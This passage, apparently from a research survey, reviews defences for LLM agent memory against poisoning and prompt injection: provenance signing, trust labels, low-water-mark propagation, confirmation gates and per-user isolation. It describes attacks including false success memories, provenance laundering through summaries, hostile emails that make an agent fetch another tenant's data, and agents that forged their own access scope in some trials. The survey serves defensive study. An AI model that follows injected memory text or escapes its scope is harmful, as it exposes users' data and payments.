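Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, combine signatures with derivation links and a check before sensitive actions. They assume an attacker who knows the whole design and controls some of the web pages, documents, tool outputs or messages that the agent reads. The attacker can't steal signing keys, alter the model or change the software that runs the agent. The system, MemLineage, works as follows:

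1. When the agent saves a memory, MemLineage records the writer, the time, the parent memories, a trust label, and hashes of the original source and the current prompt.
2. It signs the record with the writer's key and adds an entry to a Merkle log.
3. It gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new memory. An untrusted parent whose weight exceeds a threshold makes the new memory untrusted too.
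4. On retrieval, it drops any memory with an invalid signature or no log entry, and labels the rest with their trust levels.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, it checks which memories supplied the details. If one of them is untrusted, it can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and retry, or substitute a detail from a trusted source.

The agent can still use untrusted memories for harmless purposes, such as answering a question. Designs that block all recall give this up.

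Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with a signature-only system modelled on Srivastava and He's proposal. The tests followed a fixed script and used no language model, so each attack either always succeeded or always failed.

| Defence | Records from an unregistered writer | False successes signed as the agent's own | Hostile text that the agent has summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
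| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The script treated the false records of success as already signed by the agent. The table therefore confirms that signatures can't detect a misled agent, but it doesn't measure how often MemoryGraft would get its records signed. MemLineage also allowed all four types of harmless task in the script.

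The tests with real models were small. In one, the agent summarised an untrusted vendor document in the first session and retrieved the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex took the action the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini took it in 2 of 10 runs without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never took it, even without a defence. A result of 0 in 20 is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as 16%.

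Ouyang and Hou also tested the final check on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with an agent told to trust instructions in tool output. The attack succeeded in all six cases both without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage. The agent completed the user's own task in two of the six cases when MemLineage only refused the payment, and in four when MemLineage could substitute trusted details. AgentDojo has no lasting memory, so these cases test the check before payment rather than the stored provenance. The researchers also specified which bill details MemLineage should trust. A deployed system would have to get that information from a reliable source, such as the bank's own records.

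The cryptography adds little delay. Writing a memory took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved memories took 0.72, while a call to a large model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds. But these figures leave out the time needed to judge each parent's influence. The main tests skipped that step by giving every parent full weight. The more selective method uses a second language model to set the weights, which requires an extra call each time the agent saves a memory.

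### AWS's guidance

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends detecting tampering with sensitive memories by using an HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. The AWS Key Management Service computes the code when the agent saves a memory, and the system stores the code with the memory. When the agent reads the memory, the system computes the code again and treats a mismatch as evidence that someone altered the memory.

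Amazon's memory service, AgentCore Memory, already keeps an append-only history, marking outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them. AWS acknowledges that this history won't show changes made outside the normal process, so it recommends the extra code.

AWS also says that checking memories when the agent reads them catches poisoning attempts, but the check catches only those that alter a memory after the agent has saved it. The attacks in MPBench and MemoryDojo all went through the agent's normal write path, so the hostile memories would have received valid codes. The check still helps against an intruder who gets into the storage or a faulty program that corrupts it, though AWS gives no test results.

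### Missing parents and false self-reports

The reliability of a list of parents depends on how it was collected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish links the software recorded as events happened, links a person or model inferred afterwards, and links the agent itself reported. Self-reported links are the least reliable, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

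MemLineage can fail when a new memory's record doesn't name its source. Ouyang and Hou tested a case in which the agent saved text based on an untrusted source without naming it, and had not just retrieved anything that would let MemLineage infer the source. MemLineage treated the new memory as trusted and allowed the sensitive action. The same thing happened when the record named the untrusted source but gave it a weight of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3.

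Repeated summarising can have the same effect. In one simulated sequence, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link was 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth link's weight was about 0.22, so the final memory lost its untrusted label. An attacker could also hide instructions in the source to make the second model set low weights. Ouyang and Hou added protections against this but accept that some risk remains.

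They also tried a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents. This stopped the attack with the missing parent, but it would also block one of the four harmless tasks, in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email. Such a memory has no parents because the user is its original source.

It is safer to record everything in the model's prompt as a parent than to rely on the model's account of what it used. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) adds this rule to the memory system mem0 with about 140 lines of code. Under this rule, if no chain of parents connects a memory to a source, that source can't have influenced the memory, though the same information could still have reached the memory through another source or the model's training.

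However, the list includes many irrelevant parents. Under this rule, the migrations lesson would list every file still in the agent's prompt when it wrote the lesson, including files unrelated to migrations. An investigator would have more to search through, and one untrusted file could make the whole lesson untrusted. Giving the model less text each time it writes a memory reduces the problem.

### Storage costs and private data

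The provenance fields take up little space. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is 32 bytes, and a signature of the kind MemLineage uses is 64. In a store of 10,000 memories, Bhardwaj measured about 1.4 kilobytes per memory for the whole database, including data other than provenance. Keeping the parents can take far more space. A hash can confirm that a copy of an old test log is genuine, but it can't recreate a deleted log.

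Old logs and documents also preserve private data. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who tells an assistant her five-digit door code and later asks it to forget the message. By then the code may also be in a summary, a stored fact and a backup. They found that when mem0 version 2.2.1 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. Keeping only a hash of the message wouldn't necessarily protect Alice either. Anyone who knew the wording could hash it with each of the 100,000 possible codes until a hash matched.

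Ameur and colleagues tested deletion on ten long conversations containing 71 secrets that users asked the system to forget. They assumed an attacker who later obtained every file and the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the secrets. When the system gave each memory its own key and destroyed the key to the deleted message, the attacker could still recover 67 because the model had copied them into other memories.

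Their own system, LinEra, builds each memory's key from the keys of all its parents. Destroying the key to Alice's message therefore makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The list of parents stays readable, so an auditor can see which memories depended on the deleted message but not what it contained.

This protection also destroys harmless memories that merely had the deleted message among their parents. If users delete a random share p of their messages, a memory based on f of them survives with a probability of about

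(1 − p)^f.

A memory based on 100 messages thus has about a 37% chance of surviving when users delete 1% of them. In the tests, deleting 1% erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The smaller batches also led to better answers. The system can rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages, using one model call for each affected session or batch.

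An audit log can likewise keep the links without the content. MemLineage never removes an entry from its log, but each entry is only a hash of the record's identifier and signature. The owner could therefore delete the text and still prove that the record had existed. Lin and colleagues also recommend restricting who can see the full provenance. The names and times in the migrations record, for instance, show when Priya was working and what Tom approved.

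## Carrying trust labels through summaries and into actions

Provenance records help an investigator work out what went wrong, but to prevent the harm, a system has to use provenance while the agent is working. Many designs do this with a trust label, which marks how much authority a record has. The label has to stay with the content through every summary and rewrite, and the system has to check it before the agent acts.

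### Labels set by channel

A system can base a trust label on a text's wording or on the channel it arrived through. Any label based on wording is open to manipulation, because an attacker can choose the words. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) had a language model rate the reliability of statements from their phrasing. Hedged statements averaged 0.25 out of 1, while false statements in a confident, official tone scored 0.96. Singh wrote the false statements and designed the rating method, so this isn't evidence that a particular product would accept them.

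Labels based on the channel avoid this. In Aegis, the memory system that *Utility Under Attack* examines, text from the user and the system's configuration gets a higher label than text from tools, web pages or other agents. Nobody has to decide whether the text is true. A writer may give a record a lower label than its principal holds, but never a higher one, so an agent working for an outside contractor can't store a note with the finance director's authority.

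A channel label is only loosely related to truth, since users make mistakes and many web pages are accurate. The label is also wrong if the system misidentifies the channel, as a simple version of this scheme would for the website buttons that Microsoft found.

### How summaries launder provenance

Provenance laundering happens when content loses the record of its untrusted origin through summarising, rewriting or a trusted tool. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that mentions resuming a certain workflow when setting up monitors. The agent saves this as "user workflow memory" and, in a later task, mistakes the workflow for one of the user's habits.

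Xu and colleagues had six small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, write memories from material that included hostile content. The instructions asked for helpful memories and didn't mention tracking sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the hostile memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. This happened even when few of them led to a harmful action, so counting only harmful actions would miss most of these false attributions. Larger models with better instructions might make them less often.

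*Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that compaction can do the same in agents without a memory feature, because the summary blends text from different sources.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies two ways to launder content besides the agent's own summaries. A trusted tool can repeat hostile text, or an attacker can plant several sources that seem to confirm one another.

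*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that once the write path has discarded the source, a later check of the wording can't recover it. Louck tested such a check by having language models score memories from 0 to 100 for signs of malice and trying different blocking thresholds. At a threshold that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of the laundered attacks succeeded. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

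### The low-water-mark rule

The usual protection is to give a derived record the lowest label among its inputs. If a record d comes from inputs x₁, …, xₙ, then

label(d) = min{label(x₁), …, label(xₙ)}.

Kenneth Biba described this low-water-mark rule for computer systems in 1977, and Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, apply it to agent memory.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent looks up a supplier, Harbour Paper, and finds an attacker's page with false bank details. The system has three trust labels, which from lowest to highest are untrusted, agent and user.

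| Step | Content | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Harbour Paper has moved to account X | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Summary | The supplier's bank account is now X | Agent, because the agent wrote it | Untrusted |
| General rule, based on the summary and three payments the client approved | Match Harbour Paper's invoices to a purchase order, then pay account X | User, because it seems to describe the client's practice | Untrusted |
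| Proposed action | Pay £8,200 to account X | The payment goes through | The system blocks it or asks the client |

The rule uses the lowest trust label among the sources, not an average, so the three approved payments can't offset the web page's low label. Without the rule, the agent would treat the account number as more trustworthy each time it rewrote it, even though no step adds evidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

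This rule can be too strict. The advice to match invoices to purchase orders came from the approved payments, yet it gets the same low label as the account number. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each claim separately, counting only the sources that support that claim. The matching advice would then keep the user label, while the account number would stay untrusted. This requires identifying which sources support each claim. When the system can't do so, their design uses the lowest candidate label.

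Trusted tools need similar treatment. Louck's system, TMA-NM, gives a tool's output the lowest trust label among the inputs the agent passed to it. If a translation tool turns a hostile web page into English, the translation keeps the page's low label. But the rule would miss the false account number if a supplier database had taken it in last year, because the agent's query would contain nothing untrusted. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

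### The belief-memory experiment

Singh measured what happens when a label gets lost inside a trusted tool. The memory system in the experiment, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new statement shifts the probabilities according to its reliability,

r = min(provenance, content),

where "provenance" is a limit set by the channel and "content" is the confidence of the wording. Confident wording therefore can't raise a statement above its channel's limit.

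Four trusted statements first established the true value. The attacker then made between 1 and 50 false statements through a channel with a limit of 0.2. No attack succeeded in 400 trials for each number of false statements. A memory that kept the most recent value failed after a single false statement, and one that kept the most common value had failed by the tenth.

Repetition didn't help because each repeated statement made the false value less likely. If a fact has two possible values, a statement multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by r/(1 − r), which is 1/4 at r = 0.2. When r is above 0.5, each repetition adds some support, and enough of them can make the false value more likely than the true one. The defence did fail once the channel's limit passed about 0.55.

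When the same false statements came through a trusted tool, they succeeded in 100% of trials if they took on the tool's higher limit and in 0% if they kept the limit of their original source.

These results all come from a synthetic experiment that gave each source the correct trust level in advance. Singh didn't build the mechanism that would trace a statement back through a tool. The final 0% therefore shows the benefit of perfect tracking, but the experiment didn't test whether perfect tracking is achievable.

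The cap also blocked true corrections. When one arrived through a channel with a limit of 0.3, average accuracy on questions about changing or disputed facts fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest cases. In a small demonstration with a coding assistant, Nous gave the wrong answer after a true correction from a low-trust source, while a simpler memory gave the right one. This happens partly because the formula treats a statement with a reliability of 0.3 as evidence that the statement is false. Treating such statements as neutral would do less damage, but they still couldn't correct an error.

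### Why screening and ranking fell short

*Utility Under Attack* measured how useful a memory store remains after an attacker adds false facts to it. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer in wording close to the question. One claimed that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. The exchanges contained no commands or trigger phrases, and the model wrote them in one pass without testing them against the memory system. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the store, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

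Aegis screens each memory before storing it, and the screening rejected none of the 360 memories. The same process caught 83.2% of a set of prompt injections hidden in tool output when its last stage was a language-model classifier. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. So the screening worked reasonably well on commands but, like the filters in MPBench, did poorly on false statements that looked ordinary.

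Aegis also uses trust labels when it ranks memories for retrieval. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a memory is

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust,

where wₛ and wₜ are weights. Trust is 0 for untrusted text and 0.7 for ordinary conversation. An untrusted memory therefore outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity exceeds

0.7 · wₜ / wₛ.

With the weights Aegis shipped with (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60), the required lead is 0.175. The poison led the genuine evidence by 0.32 because its wording followed the question. Changing the weights to wₜ = 0.35 and wₛ = 0.45 raised the required lead to 0.544.

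| Contents of the store | No trust term | Shipped weights | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations plus poison | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with about a fifth of the honest text also labelled untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No poison, but the correct answers labelled untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The shipped weights made no detectable difference. The higher trust weight helped when the untrusted text wasn't needed. The 70.0% result overstates the benefit because the honest text labelled untrusted never contained an answer, so ranking untrusted text lower removed distractions as well as poisoned text.

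As the last row shows, the search with the higher weight returned none of the memories that contained the answers to the 120 questions. The agent mostly replied that it didn't know, which is better than giving a false answer but still makes the memory nearly useless. The penalty also affected honest text more than poison. In the first test, poison still made up 8.8% of the retrieved memories at the higher weight, down from 20.0%. An attacker can copy the wording of a likely question, which an honest source has no reason to do.

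*Utility Under Attack* proposes limiting the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering the score of untrusted text. Some untrusted evidence would then always get through, but it couldn't fill the prompt. Nobody has tested this design yet, and a limit based on trust labels would still depend on those labels being correct.

### Lower rank or less authority

Lowering a record's rank affects whether the model reads it, while denying it authority limits what it can cause once read. Without giving the Harbour Paper page authority over where a payment goes, an agent could still use it to answer "What does this website say about the supplier's bank?" A low rank might hide the page from both tasks, or from neither if the page matched the request closely enough.

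Xu and colleagues built a gate that compares the label of the supporting memory with the risk of the action. Text from outside sources is enough to support reading, but opening a new page requires support from the user's history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require the user's confirmation. In their tests, the gate let no unauthorised high-risk action through, and actions the user had confirmed still worked. Without reliable provenance, the same kind of gate stopped attacks only by rejecting legitimate actions too.

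Louck tested TMA-NM's gate on eight models. Laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% with a defence modelled on MemLineage's derivation links, and 0% with TMA-NM. The zero follows almost directly from the test design, since the labels were correct and the gate forbids exactly the actions that counted as attacks. The gate also let through legitimate actions that had independent support, which is the more informative result.

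Neither gate protects the agent's answers. In Louck's tests, false memories continued to bias answers under every defence. The agent can repeat from memory that its user has 15 playlists without calling a tool, so the gate has nothing to check. Labels on actions and safeguards for what the model reads therefore address different harms.

### ClawMMU and PerMIT

ClawMMU lets the model read untrusted text but checks the details of its actions, whereas PerMIT withholds untrusted text from the model that plans the actions until someone confirms that text.

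In ClawMMU, each piece of memory has a label that records its owner, scope, origins and authority. The lowest level of authority is Evidence, for text the model may read but not act on, and the highest is Policy, for content the owner has approved. The software around the model sets the label when text enters the prompt and calculates a new one by the low-water-mark rule when the model writes to storage. It checks the label again on retrieval, including whether the owner has since revoked a source. Before a tool call, it traces each important detail, such as the payee of a transfer, back to its source. If a forged invoice supplied the payee, the software blocks the payment unless the owner approves it.

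PerMIT, which Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, describe, divides the work between two models. The planner chooses the actions but receives only a reference, such as h₃, in place of untrusted text. A separate reader can search the text but can't use tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to her sister:

1. The planner asks the reader to find the number and receives h₃.
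2. The planner calls the email tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, and h₃ as the message.
3. A confirmation screen shows the exact text behind h₃, its source and the user's original request.
4. If the text is the phone number, the user accepts and the email goes out. If it is a planted instruction to forward private files, the user can reject it before the planner ever reads it.

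Only typed text counts as coming from the user, and pasted text stays untrusted. This rule would stop the buttons Microsoft found if the system also treated prompts filled in by a website as pasted text.

| | ClawMMU | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for actions | Untrusted text can't supply a checked detail without the owner's approval | The user has typed or approved every value that reaches a sensitive tool |
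| Guarantee for planning | None: untrusted text can still influence which tool the model calls | Hidden text can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the confirmation process displays |
| Main assumptions | The software traces values correctly, and reviewers have marked which details of each tool need checking | Labels match sources, the screen shows exactly what the agent will use, and an approval reflects what the user wants |
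| Evidence | A design without an implementation | Computer-checked proofs for the single-user core, and tests on simulated attacks |
| Measured cost | None so far | Fewer harmless tasks completed when a model makes the confirmation decisions |

Jiang and colleagues state PerMIT's guarantee for planning as a comparison of two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting conditions, user input and random choices but different untrusted text:

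DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

If the complete record of what the confirmation process displayed and what the user decided (DT) is the same in two runs, the planner's behaviour (Beh) is also the same. The guarantee doesn't cover text that a user has approved, even if it turns out to be harmful.

This difference in planning matters for stored experience because some of MemoryGraft's false records advise skipping a validation step. An agent that follows this advice may leave out a tool call, so ClawMMU has no suspicious payee or address to trace. Hu and colleagues accept this limit because controlling the model's choice of tool would require software that can interpret the text and the model's reasoning. PerMIT would withhold the record from the planner until a reviewer confirmed it, but the reviewer might not recognise the advice as dangerous.

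### What PerMIT costs

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants text in an agent's memory and a later conversation about a sensitive subject triggers it. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the user's private data to the attacker. The table gives the range over four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. Usefulness is the harmonic mean of the success rates on seven kinds of harmless task, so it is zero if the agent fails every task of any one kind.

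| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness | Harmless confirmation requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based memory, no defence | 0–80% | 54–99% | – |
| Search-based memory, session-wide block | 0% | 0% | – |
| PerMIT, every request approved | 0–10% | 86–96% | 0% |
| PerMIT, every decision correct | 0% | 86–96% | 0% |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 0% | 79–90% | 9–14% |
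| PerMIT, a model with 4 billion weights decides | 0% | 50–80% | 8–32% |

Few attacks succeeded even when PerMIT approved every request, so withholding text from the planner seems to provide much of the protection. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its results provide little evidence about PerMIT's security. The benchmark also has only about 20 attack cases for each setting, so a 0% result is as uncertain here as in MemLineage's tests.

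Usefulness with and without PerMIT is hard to compare because PerMIT also replaces the memory search. When given correct decisions, three of the models were more useful with PerMIT than with the undefended search, while GPT-5.4's usefulness fell from 99% to 86%. Different ways of deciding are easier to compare because the rest of the system stays the same. For Kimi K2.5, replacing correct decisions with those of the 4-billion-parameter model cut usefulness from 90% to 50%.

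### When too little stays trusted

The low-water-mark rule can spread low labels through a store until few records have any authority. Suppose that 10% of an agent's inputs are untrusted and that it writes each lesson from 20 inputs chosen at random. Only about 12% of these lessons (0.9²⁰, the same calculation as for deletion in LinEra) would keep a higher label. A rule that the agent derives from several such lessons would be even less likely to keep one.

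ClawMMU goes further by counting the model as an input with the lowest authority, because hostile text can influence anything the model writes. Every lesson an agent writes therefore starts as Evidence and can't authorise an action until the owner raises its label. A lesson can still be useful before then. For example, ERL's advice to look up email addresses before sending a message doesn't need authority of its own as long as the address comes from a trusted contact list, but a lesson that contains the address would need approval.

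Labelling a whole session is much more restrictive. The session-wide block in the Trojan Hippo tests marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads outside text, then stops all outgoing messages. Its usefulness score was 0%, but this exaggerates the effect because some of the benchmark's harmless tasks require the agent to send a message after reading such text. The ordinary average over the seven kinds of task was 47% to 67% with search-based memory. Even those scores represent a large loss for an email assistant, which mainly reads and replies to outside text.

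This block also failed in some tests with other types of memory, where attacks on GLM-5 succeeded in 10% of cases. Jiang and colleagues traced the failures to a search tool that updated one record of the session's trust level but not the one the email tool read. A label protects the agent only if every tool that changes or uses it does so correctly.

Labels on individual claims or values keep an agent more useful than labels on whole records or sessions, but they require more accurate tracking. If the system can't tell where a value came from, it must either trust the value or block it. Louck tested both policies in a system that relied on derivation links. When the system trusted values of unclear origin, 78% of attacks that passed through the agent's own summaries succeeded. Blocking those values reduced this to zero, but also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. When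 trusted tools repeated hostile text, 74% of attacks succeeded under either policy.

### Who may raise a label

A system needs some way to raise trust labels, because much useful information comes from outside it. For example, a supplier's new bank details may be genuine. When Louck removed TMA-NM's method for raising labels, attacks still failed, but success on harmless tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

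TMA-NM raises the authority of a value if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as an internal supplier register and the bank. Copies of the same web page don't count. The user can also authorise an action once, for a specific tool, value and amount. In ClawMMU only the owner can raise a label. The owner may also give standing permission, for example to pay the rent each month, but this applies only if no untrusted text was in the prompt when the model proposed the payment. Otherwise an attacker's text could trigger or redirect the payment.

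PerMIT can also combine approvals from many users of a shared store. Once enough of them approve an entry, others can use it without confirming it again. Jiang and colleagues tested this with up to 90 agents on simulated telephone-support tasks and required ten approvals for each entry. None of 12 planted instructions reached the approved set. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, new agents scored 0.65 out of 1 without shared knowledge, 0.80 with the 48 approved entries and 0.88 with all 71 unfiltered entries. The filter therefore seems to have excluded some useful knowledge, although the longer prompt may also have raised the unfiltered score.

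Ten approvals may be weaker evidence than they seem, because each community used a single model family to both write and review the entries. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, correlated mistakes made it easier for a harmful entry to gain approval.

### Careless confirmation

A trust label can't be more reliable than the decision to raise it. PerMIT's guarantee for actions depends on users approving only what they intend, and Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a user into giving a real confirmation. A user who approves everything removes most of the protection the gate adds. In PerMIT's tests, approving everything let 10% of attacks succeed on two of the four models.

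Frequent requests could encourage this habit. In 120 harmless checks, PerMIT made between 98 and 125 confirmation requests, depending on the models. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how long people take to review such requests or how often they approve harmful ones. They also didn't test attackers who repeatedly adjust their text to fool a particular reviewer.

PerMIT reduces the number of requests by remembering approvals, but this makes each approval broader. An approval covers an exact value for a named tool, without limiting the task, purpose or time. Suppose a user approves a former colleague's address for a lunch invitation and later approves a payroll summary for an email to the accountant. The agent could then send the payroll summary to the former colleague without asking again, because the user has approved both values for the email tool. TMA-NM's single-use authorisations would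 prevent this but would require more requests.

A person asked to approve an £8,200 payment to Harbour Paper may quickly approve it unless the request includes the fact that the account number is new and came from a web page. The system can include this only if every summary since the agent read the page has kept the account number's trust label and source.

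## Separating users, teams and agents

A record that one person can fully trust may still be wrong for another. For example, if one of the accounting firm's clients really does pay Harbour Paper through a new account, that client's approval doesn't make the rule right for the firm's other client.

Isolation should prevent any principal from reading another's experience (confidentiality) or altering how another's agent behaves (integrity). A system can achieve one without the other. A shared store of general tips may contain nothing private, yet one user's bad tip can affect every user's agent. If only an administrator can write to the store, users can't alter one another's agents, but they can all read any private detail the administrator puts there.

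### Non-interference as a test

Principal A does not interfere with principal B if changing A's inputs leaves B's outputs unchanged. Let h_A and h′_A be any two histories of A's use of the system, and let x_B be B's requests. If both runs start from the same state and make the same random choices, non-interference requires

Out_B(h_A, x_B) = Out_B(h′_A, x_B),

where Out_B includes the agent's actions for B as well as its answers. This condition covers both aims. If nothing A does changes what B's agent produces, B can't learn A's secrets from it and A can't alter its behaviour. PerMIT's guarantee for planning has the same form, except that it compares runs with different untrusted text instead of different users.

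An operator could test the condition by giving A a history that contains an invented code name and a harmless habit, such as rounding amounts to whole pounds. The operator would then run B on tasks where either might appear, with and without A's history. The operator would need to repeat the runs because a model's output can vary even when its prompt stays the same. Comparing B's prompts is simpler. If they are identical with and without A's history, A's records can't have influenced the model through the prompts.

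Tests can find interference but can't rule it out. Even if 60 comparisons show no difference, the true rate of interference could be as high as 6%. Strict non-interference also forbids B's agent from learning anything from A, so a company that wants some sharing has to specify which records are exceptions.

### SEAGENT's per-user separation

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which monitors an agent's tool calls and blocks those that break a security policy. In one example, the owner and guests of a smart home use the same agent. The owner asks it to read recent messages, and a guest's instruction to open the front door reaches the model in the same prompt. This attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence based on fine-tuning.

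SEAGENT handles memory as follows:

1. It saves each user request and tool response with its origin and a unique identifier.
2. After each request, it clears the agent's working context and its map of information flows.
3. For a new request, a model selects relevant saved entries but can't rewrite them.
4. SEAGENT restores the links between those entries and their sources, so that its policies still apply.

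With several users, SEAGENT keeps each one's history and execution paths separate. The owner's agent therefore can't retrieve a guest's earlier conversation.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their tests, but this result does not measure the separation between users. Their policies cover hostile tool results, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and misleading messages between agents. To stop direct attacks by malicious users, Ji and colleagues rely on isolation, which they present as a property of the design.

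The design also assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that attackers can't interfere with the running software. Separate histories don't prevent two users from affecting each other through a tool they share. In the smart home, for example, guests can leave messages for the owner, so a guest can always send text to the owner's agent. Separating histories doesn't block that text, so SEAGENT's policies have to handle it. The separation also works only if the system correctly identifies who is making each request.

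### Stores, filters and ownership checks

Lin and colleagues express the requirement for retrieval as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}.

A principal's query may return only records whose scope includes that principal. A system can enforce this by giving each principal a separate store, by filtering a shared store on an owner field, or by checking who owns each result before the model reads it.

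Lin and colleagues also describe MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues (2026) that used synthetic users. It traced leaks between users to searches of a pooled store that returned other users' records. Any one of the three methods could block this route, so the choice between them depends mainly on what happens when a programmer makes a mistake and how well the search still works.

| Method | If one search route omits the check | Effect on the search |
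|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Other users' records stay out of reach unless the system opens the wrong store | Users can't benefit from each other's lessons |
| Owner filter during the search | Other users' records can reach the model | The search returns the best matches among permitted records |
| Ownership check on the results | Other users' records can reach the model | Other users' records can take places that the user's own records would have filled |

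If a search returns five records and four belong to other people, checking ownership afterwards leaves only one, even if the user has more that would help. Filtering by owner before the results are chosen avoids this but may still fall short of strict non-interference. Some search methods give more weight to words that are rare across the whole store, so one user's records can change the ranking of another's.

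Programmers sometimes omit the checks that keep users' and agents' data separate. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a system called AgentMemory failed its test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, a shared search function did not filter by agent.

Commands that change records need the same protection. *memorywire* (2026) considers an operator who guesses the identifier of another agent's memory and tries to approve, delete or merge it. Its software prevents this by requiring both the memory's identifier and that of the agent it belongs to. But its human operators all share one access token, so the software can't distinguish between them.

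Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that a service with n tools and m database tables can have up to n × m places where a programmer might forget a filter, and forgetting one causes no error message. They recommend applying the filter at a single point beneath all the tools, preferably in the database. A query that bypasses the database's protected views then fails, whereas one that bypasses an application filter can return every customer's data.

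### Why the model must not name the principal

A filter can work correctly and still return the wrong records if the request names the wrong owner. Many online services let the caller name a tenant (one of several customer organisations that share a system) and then check that the caller may access it. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because its code determines which tenant it names. It is less safe for an agent, because a model generates the tenant's name and hostile text can influence what it generates.

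Suppose an accountant can access data for clients A and B, and asks her agent to summarise A's emails. One email contains an instruction to fetch B's accounts. The agent names B in its tool call, and the service confirms that the accountant may see B's data and returns it. Every check has worked as designed, but B's accounts are now in the prompt for A's work.

Baig and colleagues describe what one successful attack can reach as

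Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p),

where E(p) is the set of tenants that principal p may access and Rows(t) is tenant t's data. The danger therefore extends to every client the accountant handles, not just the one she is working for.

The design by Baig and colleagues removes the tenant from the tool's parameters. The service takes the permitted scope from a token signed by the company's identity system and ignores any other claim of identity in the request. The researchers compared designs in 373 trials, using eight model configurations and two ways of connecting the agent to its tools.

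- With a correctly validated tenant parameter, the service granted 26 of 26 attempts to read data outside the intended scope. This amounts to 26 of the 41 trials (63%) that gave the agent a plausible pretext.
- With the parameter removed, no tool call could express such a request. In 12 of 56 trials (21%), however, the agent escaped the restriction by forging its scope, which the system had stored where the agent could write to it.

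None of these figures is a success rate over all 373 trials. The 26 of 26 reflects the validation rule, which approves any tenant the caller is entitled to access. The 26 of 41 also depends on how often the models made the attempt. The 12 forgeries show that removing a parameter isn't enough if the agent can still change the scope.

The design still has a gap for people who work with several tenants. When a tool must act on one tenant, the agent chooses from a list of those the user may access, so the accountant's agent could confuse A with B. The firm could prevent this by issuing a credential for one client at a time.

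An experience store needs the same protection for writing as for retrieval. The software should take a new record's owner from the session's verified credential. If the model supplies the owner, hostile text could cause it to save a record under someone else's name, and that person's agent would later retrieve the record as its own.

During development, Baig and colleagues found that when verifying credentials, their software treated digits from other writing systems as ordinary ones, so several different-looking group names gave access to the same tenant. On a production database, one method of filtering by a set of tenants made queries 57 times slower, although a different query restored the speed where the tenant field had an index.

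### When honest users interfere

Users can affect each other without meaning to. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. In an example from the paper, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets 2 instead of 0.

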